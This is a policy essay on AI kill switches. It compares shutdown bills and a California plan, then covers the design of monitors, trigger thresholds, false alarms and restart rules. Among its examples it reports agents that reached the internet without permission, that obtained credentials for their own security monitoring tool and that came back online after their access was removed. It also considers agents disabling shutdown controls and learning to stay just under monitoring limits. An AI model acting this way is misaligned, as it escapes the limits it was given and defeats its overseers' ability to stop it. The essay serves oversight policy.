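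The state would step in only if a company failed or refused to act. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could issue an order only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the company could ask a court to block it temporarily. The emergency services office would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

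California could therefore act before a disaster, and its plan includes the restart condition that the federal bill lacks. But "imminent" is also hard to judge. OpenAI staff saw warning signs for weeks without concluding that an attack was coming, and a state official would usually know less than they did.

Faster reporting could reduce that problem. CalMatters reports that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would drop from 15 days to 48 hours, and Wiblin says companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. On 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. If that had counted as a loss of control under these rules, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state by 28 May, six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

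| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | California's 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must be able to stop | Training, and every copy it controls | Output, access and the system as a whole | Training, agents and access |
| Who checks that it can | An independent auditor, every year | DHS, after an order | Independent bodies, periodically |
| When officials can order a stop | Never, though they could ask a court | After a covered incident | On compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of lost control |
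| When the order ends | Up to the court | No rule | When the imminent danger has passed |
| Automatic halt | Not required | Not required | Not among the published recommendations |
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In a House committee in late November 2026 | Recommendations only |

All three plans concern shutdown capabilities, as does the "stop" button in the EU's AI Act. A company could comply by using a circuit breaker, but it could also use a procedure that depends on somebody noticing the problem.

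### Where the proposals stood in late 2026

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. On 26 November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, although House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists other recent proposals, including a kill switch bill from Rep. Kean and a Senate bill, S. 5417.

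California's legislators return on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Wiblin, who supports the plan, warns that an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it but needs a two-thirds vote. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

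The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would also limit what California can do by barring states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's description of the bill does not include shutdown orders in that list, so California might keep its power to order a shutdown but lose the reports and audits it needs to know when to use it. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

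### Copies on other people's computers

The most basic objection is that a company can't switch off a model it doesn't control. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges this problem for models running on independent servers. Even a company's own model has no single off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that the strongest systems run across many computers, and that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop one designed to evade them.

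Feldgoise and colleagues treat the kill switch as a set of possible interventions at several levels, from the chips and power supply up to the software and networks through which a model acts. Each level has an owner who can carry out the intervention and who may not be the model's developer. Interventions at each level can be narrow or broad. A data centre's operator can disconnect one chip or shut down the whole site, and a network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many.

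The right intervention depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the developer can suspend the account or block the address. If an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, several owners may have to act together. Before issuing an order, officials have to find out where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who can carry it out and how to check that it worked.

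Under the federal bill, DHS could give an order to the covered company but not to an unrelated data centre that held a copy of the model, unless the data centre's owner also met the coverage test. SB 1047 would have required an off switch for large clusters, but its threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second corresponds to roughly 100,000 modern AI chips. One copy of a large model can run on a few dozen chips or fewer, so an escaped copy could have run on a cluster far too small for the rule to cover.

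Supporters can reply that a law doesn't have to reach every copy to be useful. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes Lieu saying that advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, "are already doing" unauthorised hacks. A company that controls the weights can at least stop the copies on its own servers. This argument is good for the incidents of 2026, but it will weaken if downloadable models become capable of the same attacks.

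### Services that depend on a model

A shutdown order would also stop harmless uses of the model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of how businesses that rely on a frontier model would keep operating during a shutdown. A bank might lose a customer service tool, which is a nuisance, but the loss could be much more serious for a hospital that used the same model to sort emergency calls.

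SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown poses to critical infrastructure, and the federal bill would require DHS to do the same when it writes its rules. Measures milder than a shutdown help only if they target the right users. Halving a model's output for everyone slows a hospital as much as a rogue agent. Suspending the agent's account would avoid this, if the company can identify the account.

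Moving customers to an earlier version is often a good fallback, but that version may have the same fault, and Knight Capital made its losses worse by going back to old code. Only the hospital, not the developer, can prepare a hospital to work without any AI model, by keeping another system or enough trained staff. The original version of Montana's bill required operators of critical infrastructure to have and test a plan for this, but neither the federal bill nor SB 1047 includes a similar duty for customers. Some companies have started adding kill switch terms to their AI contracts anyway, according to TechTarget.

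Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the federal bill, argues that shutdown controls will help the industry: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He says developers who can stop their agents will be able to sell them for riskier work. That may be true when customers can rely on the developer to use the switch carefully. But if officials can use it too, customers face a new risk, and the switch's effect on their trust depends on how predictable the officials' orders are.

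### Attacks on the switch

Anyone who can break into a shutdown mechanism can use it to take a service offline. An attacker might also forge a government order. The danger would be greatest if a government agency could operate a single switch remotely. The federal bill avoids this by leaving the controls with each company.

A company can make its own switch harder to misuse by requiring two people to approve a shutdown, but this also makes an emergency shutdown harder. Suppose each authorised person is unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the others. If two particular people both have to approve, the company can't shut down its model almost 10% of the time. If any two of three people are enough, this falls to about 0.7%, and a thief still needs two people's credentials. The arithmetic is the same as for sensors in a refinery, and both systems are vulnerable to a single failure that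 affects all three parts. Here, one stolen password database could expose all three people's credentials.

The shutdown controls also have to be inaccessible to the model. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with access to the shutdown controls could disable them or shut down a system that was monitoring it.

### Political misuse

A government could use a shutdown power against a company it disliked, or against a model whose answers embarrassed it. The vague triggers make this easier, since officials looking for an unintended goal or a concealed action could probably find one in any large model. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when this would be justified.

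The federal bill has some protection against abuse. DHS must consult two other officials, report to Congress and defend its order in court if the company challenges it. But the officials belong to the same administration, and the report and any hearing come after the order. A company could presumably ask the court for an emergency stay, but without one, its model might be offline for a week before DHS answered its first request. The bill also exempts non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information laws, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified.

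California's plan is more protective because it requires compelling evidence and the use of the least restrictive measure. Wiblin still expects companies to challenge a law based on it, arguing that it violates free speech or due process or regulates activity outside the state.

Supporters of the federal bill reasonably reply that the government can already stop a model without it. In June 2026 it used an export rule against two Anthropic models, a method Lieu's office calls awkward. A dedicated law would at least specify the grounds for an order and how to appeal it. But the bill does not limit the use of export rules or any other existing power, so an administration that wanted to avoid the new safeguards could use an export rule again.

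## Trigger conditions compared across the cases

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials order a shutdown after ten deaths, whereas American stock exchanges halt trading within seconds of a 7% fall in an index. The table compares these triggers with others from the earlier cases.

| Case | Measurement | Threshold | Who or what acts | How fast | Fallback | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
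| F-16 ground collision system | Predicted recovery path against a terrain map | A set margin above the ground | The aircraft | At once | Roll upright and pull up | The pilot |
| Chemical reactor | Temperature | 210 °C, in the earlier example | A separate protection system | Seconds | Feed shut, emergency cooling on | Plant operators |
| American stock market | Fall in the S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | The exchanges | Seconds | Closed market | The exchanges, after 15 minutes or the next day |
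| EU trading algorithms | Repeated executions of one strategy | The firm's own maximum | The firm's system | At once | Strategy off | A designated person |
| UN Regulation 157 | Driver's response to a takeover prompt | None for ten seconds | The car | About 19 seconds from 130 km/h | Standstill with hazard lights on | The driver |
| FDA change control plan | Accuracy of a retrained version | Criteria in the plan | The manufacturer | Before release | The existing version | The manufacturer, once a version passes |
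| Michigan's sepsis alerts | Nurses' complaints | None | A hospital committee | Three to four weeks | Clinical judgement | Not specified |
| Cruise in California | Safety and honesty | No figure | The state's DMV | 22 days | No driverless service | The DMV |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Unusual activity | None for halting | OpenAI staff | 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert | An end to the tests | OpenAI |
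| AI Kill Switch Act | Deaths, damage, interference, concealment or loss of control | Ten deaths or $100 million, with no figure for the rest | The company, on an order from DHS | As soon as practicable | Depends on the order | No rule |

In the first five rows, a machine acts on a number within about 20 seconds. In the last four, people have to judge whether something has gone wrong, which took between hours and weeks in the three real cases. Automation alone wouldn't make these responses as fast, because a machine can halt a system within seconds only if it can measure the danger within seconds, and no instrument measures whether a company has been honest with its regulator or whether a sepsis alert is still useful.

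### Eight kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What it detects early | What it misses | If the system keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on outputs or rates | Runaway orders, messages or movements | Harm from many acts that are each within the limit | Still works |
| Departure from the operating envelope | A machine running out of room to recover | Hazards missing from the engineers' model | Works while the machine's physical limits stay the same |
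| Disagreement with a simpler reference | A sudden odd decision | Errors that both programs make | Trips more often as the system improves |
| Distribution shift | Unfamiliar inputs, before anyone knows the outcomes | Familiar inputs that have changed their meaning | Works with a fixed baseline, but a moving one may drift |
| Falling performance | Little, because outcomes arrive late | Rare errors | Each update restarts the count |
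| Loss of a signal or of human response | A broken link or a sleeping driver | Bad decisions by a system that is still responding | Still works |
| Harm already done | Nothing | Everything before the first harm | Still works |
| Official order | Hazards nobody set a threshold for | Whatever officials don't hear about | Works if officials have current information |

A fixed limit on outputs stays valid as the system learns because it doesn't depend on the system's parameters. The main risk is that a system trained to avoid interruptions learns to stay just under the limit, much as traders change their behavior near a market's threshold, which is known as the magnet effect.

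Triggers that compare a system with its own recent past are much less reliable. Suppose an AI agent sends 1,000 messages a day, and the number grows by 0.5% a day as the agent learns. A monitor trips if the day's count is 20% above the average for the previous 30 days. The count never gets more than 8% above that average, so the monitor never trips, even though after a year the agent is sending over 6,000 messages a day. A monitor that used the original 1,000 as a fixed baseline would trip on day 37. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) calls this problem "reference contamination" and reports it in tests where agents' use of tools gradually changed.

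But a fixed baseline can become outdated, as the stock market's 350-point trigger was in 1997. A sensible compromise is to let the baseline move and add a wider, fixed limit. If the monitor also tripped at twice the original count, it would stop the agent on day 139.

A circuit breaker can trip when the learning system disagrees with a simpler program, which engineers can lock so that it doesn't change. ACAS Xu's developers, for example, could compare its networks with the lookup table that the networks were meant to replace. But engineers use learning because they expect it to outperform the simpler program, so a disagreement may mean that the system has improved. This trigger works best when the simpler program only rules out clearly wrong actions, such as turning toward another aircraft.

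Triggers that depend on people can fail even when the danger is obvious and anyone may act. Perez describes a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator in Massachusetts in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. An official order takes even longer because officials must first learn of the danger. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to companies, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Companies would usually know sooner, but they lose money by stopping. In September 2026, Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's attempt to fast-track the bill.

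### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms when the hazard is rare. Suppose a hazard arises once in 10,000 hours. A monitor checks for it every hour, detects 99% of hazards, and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the checks when there is no hazard. Over 10,000 hours, the expected numbers are:

True trips: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

False trips: 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10

The chance that a given trip is real is therefore 0.99/(0.99 + 10), or 9%. A fleet of 1,000 such machines would have about 24 false trips and two or three real ones every day.

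The breaker is worth having if one accident would do more harm than ten needless halts. That is clearly true for a bathroom outlet, but it may be false for a car that stops in a live motorway lane.

False alarms also tire the people who review them. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports that reviewers of public health data who received thousands of alerts a day stopped using them and went back to inspecting the data by hand.

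One remedy is to repeat the check twice and trip only if all three results agree. If the errors are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion. The monitor still detects 0.99³ of the hazards, or 97%. But a dirty sensor could cause all three false alarms, and the remedy works much less well if some false alarms persist in this way:

| Rule for tripping | True trips in 10,000 hours | False trips in 10,000 hours | Chance that a trip is real |
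|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| Three checks, independent errors | 0.97 | 0.00001 | Over 99.99% |
| Three checks, 10% of false alarms persist | 0.97 | 1 | 49% |
| Three checks, 50% of false alarms persist | 0.97 | 5 | 16% |

Voting among sensors has the same weakness, and the solution is also the same: each check should measure something different.

Confirmation also delays a halt, by two hours if checks are hourly. Checking every second would cut the delay to two seconds, but the errors would be less independent because conditions hardly change in a second. Even short delays can matter, since Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute and the unconscious F-16 pilot fell more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds.

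*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a real monitor that raised an alarm only when three different drift detectors agreed. This took about ten minutes after a software update changed how a parking service behaved. That delay is reasonable for an alarm that recommends retraining, but it would be far too long for braking.

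### Choosing the threshold

Researchers usually choose a threshold by running the monitor on recorded examples. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this for a monitor that scores a language model's answer while the model is still writing it. A low score raises the alarm. They pick the highest threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Here n is the number of harmless examples, R is the share of them that would cause a false alarm, and ε is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. The false-alarm rate on future answers then averages at most ε, as long as those answers resemble the examples. Even if no example causes a false alarm, a limit of 1% requires at least 99 examples, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999.

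An operator can instead limit missed hazards. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) sets a pilot's warning this way, and *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that a missed event is often worse than a false alarm. But the examples must then be hazards, and by the same arithmetic, limiting misses to 1% requires at least 99 of them. A single machine that meets one hazard every 10,000 hours would take about 113 years to produce them, so engineers have to stage or simulate most of their examples.

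A well-chosen threshold can't make up for a poor signal. Schirmer and colleagues compared two signals for detecting wrong answers to mathematical problems. At a false-alarm rate near 30%, a separate model trained to check reasoning detected over 90% of the wrong answers, compared with about half for the answering model's own confidence. This is evidence against triggers that rely on a model's own confidence, such as the Alan Turing Institute's example of a medical system that halts when its confidence drops below 85%.

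Thresholds also have to allow for repeated checks. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five common drift detectors for 30 simulated days on data that did not drift. One of them, the population stability index, divides the data into ten groups and compares the group sizes with those in a reference set. With only 50 records a day, the group sizes varied so much by chance that the detector gave a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it did so on fewer than two. Another detector, MMD, gave almost no false alarms but missed nearly all the drift that Singh introduced, so a regulator cannot judge a detector by its false alarms alone.

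Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, limit the chance of any false alarm during a whole run, however often the monitor checks. They start with a barrier function B, a learned score of danger that should not rise on average if the system is as safe as its developers believe. The monitor works like a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that B will rise. After each step, the gambler's money M changes to

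M × (1 + bδ)

where δ is the change in B and b is the size of the bet. If B does not rise on average, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm at M = 100 therefore limits false alarms to 1% of runs.

This also delays detection. If a real problem multiplies M by 1.1 at each step, the alarm comes after 49 steps, compared with 32 steps for a limit of 5%. The limit also applies to each run separately, so a robot that completes 1,000 runs a week could still have ten false alarms a week. The alarm is evidence that B is no longer valid, but it does not directly predict an accident.

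### When the threshold stops fitting

A threshold based on recorded runs assumes that conditions stay the same. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, sensor drift and changes in operators' behaviour can all break this assumption. Even without such changes, the false alarm rate can be well above its target. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on simulated robot arms, with thresholds chosen to give 5% false alarms. On new runs, one monitor gave about 7% and another 26.5%.

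Changing a system or its task can make a monitor almost useless. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, controlled by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. On the task it had learned from, a monitor scored a failing run as riskier than a successful one 62% of the time. After a switch to another task or another version of the control model, this fell to 53.6%, little better than chance. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because failing runs are barely more likely to score higher than successful ones.

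Jadhav and colleagues then let the monitor learn. After each run, it received the outcome and refitted its last layer, which raised the figure to 65.6%. Its threshold τ moved only after successful runs:

τ ← τ + η(A − α)

A is 1 if the run caused an alarm and 0 if not, α is the target false-alarm rate, and η is the step size. A false alarm raises the threshold, and a success without an alarm lowers it slightly. The update has to leave out failed runs because an alarm during one of them is correct. If half of all runs failed and the target were an alarm on 10% of all runs, the monitor would miss at least four failures in five.

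These results show that a monitor can adapt along with the system it watches, but 65.6% is still poor for a circuit breaker. The method also needs a correct label for every run and enough failures to learn from, which a rare hazard doesn't provide. A monitor that learns is itself an adaptive algorithm, so engineers can't verify it just once.

### Slow, restrict, revert or halt

A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if its first response is cheap. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the time a robot saves when a monitor stops failing runs early with the cost of needless resets. They assumed that one reset costs as much as the time for ten typical successful runs. For 1,000 runs, their figures for one monitor work out as follows:

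| | Number of runs | Effect of each, in resets | Total, in resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped early | 121 of 137 | 0.09 saved | 11 saved |
| Successful runs stopped by mistake | 63 of 863 | 1.24 lost | 78 lost |

The robot would do better without a monitor unless the false-alarm rate were below about 1%. When the same alarms triggered a short recovery manoeuvre instead of a reset, the monitors' net harm to performance was 3 to 13 times smaller, but no monitor was clearly better than running the robot without one.

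The failures in these simulations caused no harm because the robot only ran out of time. If stopping a failing run also prevented damage worth one reset, the early stops would save about 132 resets, or about 54 after subtracting the 78 lost to mistaken stops, and the monitor would be well worth having. A milder response also needs separate testing. With one control model, the manoeuvre raised the number of failing runs that could still be rescued from 14 to 34 out of 66. With a deliberately weakened model, using the manoeuvre instead of continuing lowered that number from 51 to 41 out of 87.

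Slowing a machine gives the monitor time to confirm an alarm. The trolley from the earlier example needs 40 metres to brake from 20 metres per second but only 10 metres from half that speed. The monitor could therefore halve the speed at the first alarm and stop the trolley if two more checks confirmed the alarm.

Restricting a system removes only the dangerous part of what it does. Tomašev and colleagues suggest limiting how often particular AI agents can make requests. Their triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking over a resource, and how fast agents create new tools.

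Going back to an earlier version helps if an update caused the fault, but not if the model's surroundings changed. The developer also has to keep enough old versions. The hospital that needed seven months to detect a decline in its sepsis model might have to go back about 30 weekly versions, without knowing which was the last good one.

A gradual response is riskier when the system works around each restriction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) nevertheless recommends a planned escalation of measures for adversarial incidents, and compares it to the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy. The comparison seems weak, because a rival government can recognise a warning and back down, but an AI agent may just use the extra time. OpenAI removed its agents' access to a service on 5 July 2026, and they were on the internet again within three days.

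### Rules for restarting

Perez examined 40 laws and other AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explains when it may start again.

The right rule for restarting a system depends on why it stopped. A timer suits a hazard that may pass by itself, such as panic in a stock market. A 15-minute pause won't fix a defective algorithm, so somebody has to find the fault before restarting it. With a learning system, they must also decide which version to restart and whether it may learn from data collected during the incident. If an attacker corrupted that data, learning from it could bring the fault back.

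The US government justified its order against Anthropic's Fable 5 model by citing a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's restart of the model in June 2026 depended on fixing that fault. According to Perez, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the method, and access returned in stages until 1 July. Tying the restart to the original fault makes the condition easy to check, but blocking one method does not rule out others.

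Restarting in stages limits the damage if a repair has failed. Suppose a fault used to affect one task in 1,000. By the 3/p rule, the repaired system has to complete 3,000 tasks without the fault to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now lower. A service that normally handles 10,000 tasks an hour could complete them in 18 minutes at full capacity, but a failed repair would then cause about ten faults an hour. At 5% of capacity, the test would take six hours, and a failed repair would cause about one fault every two hours.

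### What a regulator could check

A regulator can check whether a monitor has its own sensors, power supply and passwords, but a test is more convincing. An inspector could feed the main system corrupted data, or give a test agent every password it could plausibly obtain, and see whether the breaker still trips. The password test is realistic because OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

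Drills should measure the time from the trigger to the system's last action, because Khan found that agents' tools can keep working after the software reports that it has stopped. Showing with 95% confidence that a halt fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 successful drills, or nearly six years of weekly ones. A software company could run them every night on a copy of its system, but each restart of a refinery is dangerous, so a refinery has to test sensors and valves separately.

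Companies can easily log false trips, but a missed trip leaves no entry in the log. Regulators have to look for missed trips in accident and near-miss reports, or plant harmless test hazards and count how many the monitor detects. A log with no false trips can also indicate a problem. The monitor that checks every hour with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% should produce about nine false trips a year. If its log showed none, someone would most likely have disconnected the monitor or loosened its threshold. Companies should therefore also have to record every change to a threshold and who made it.
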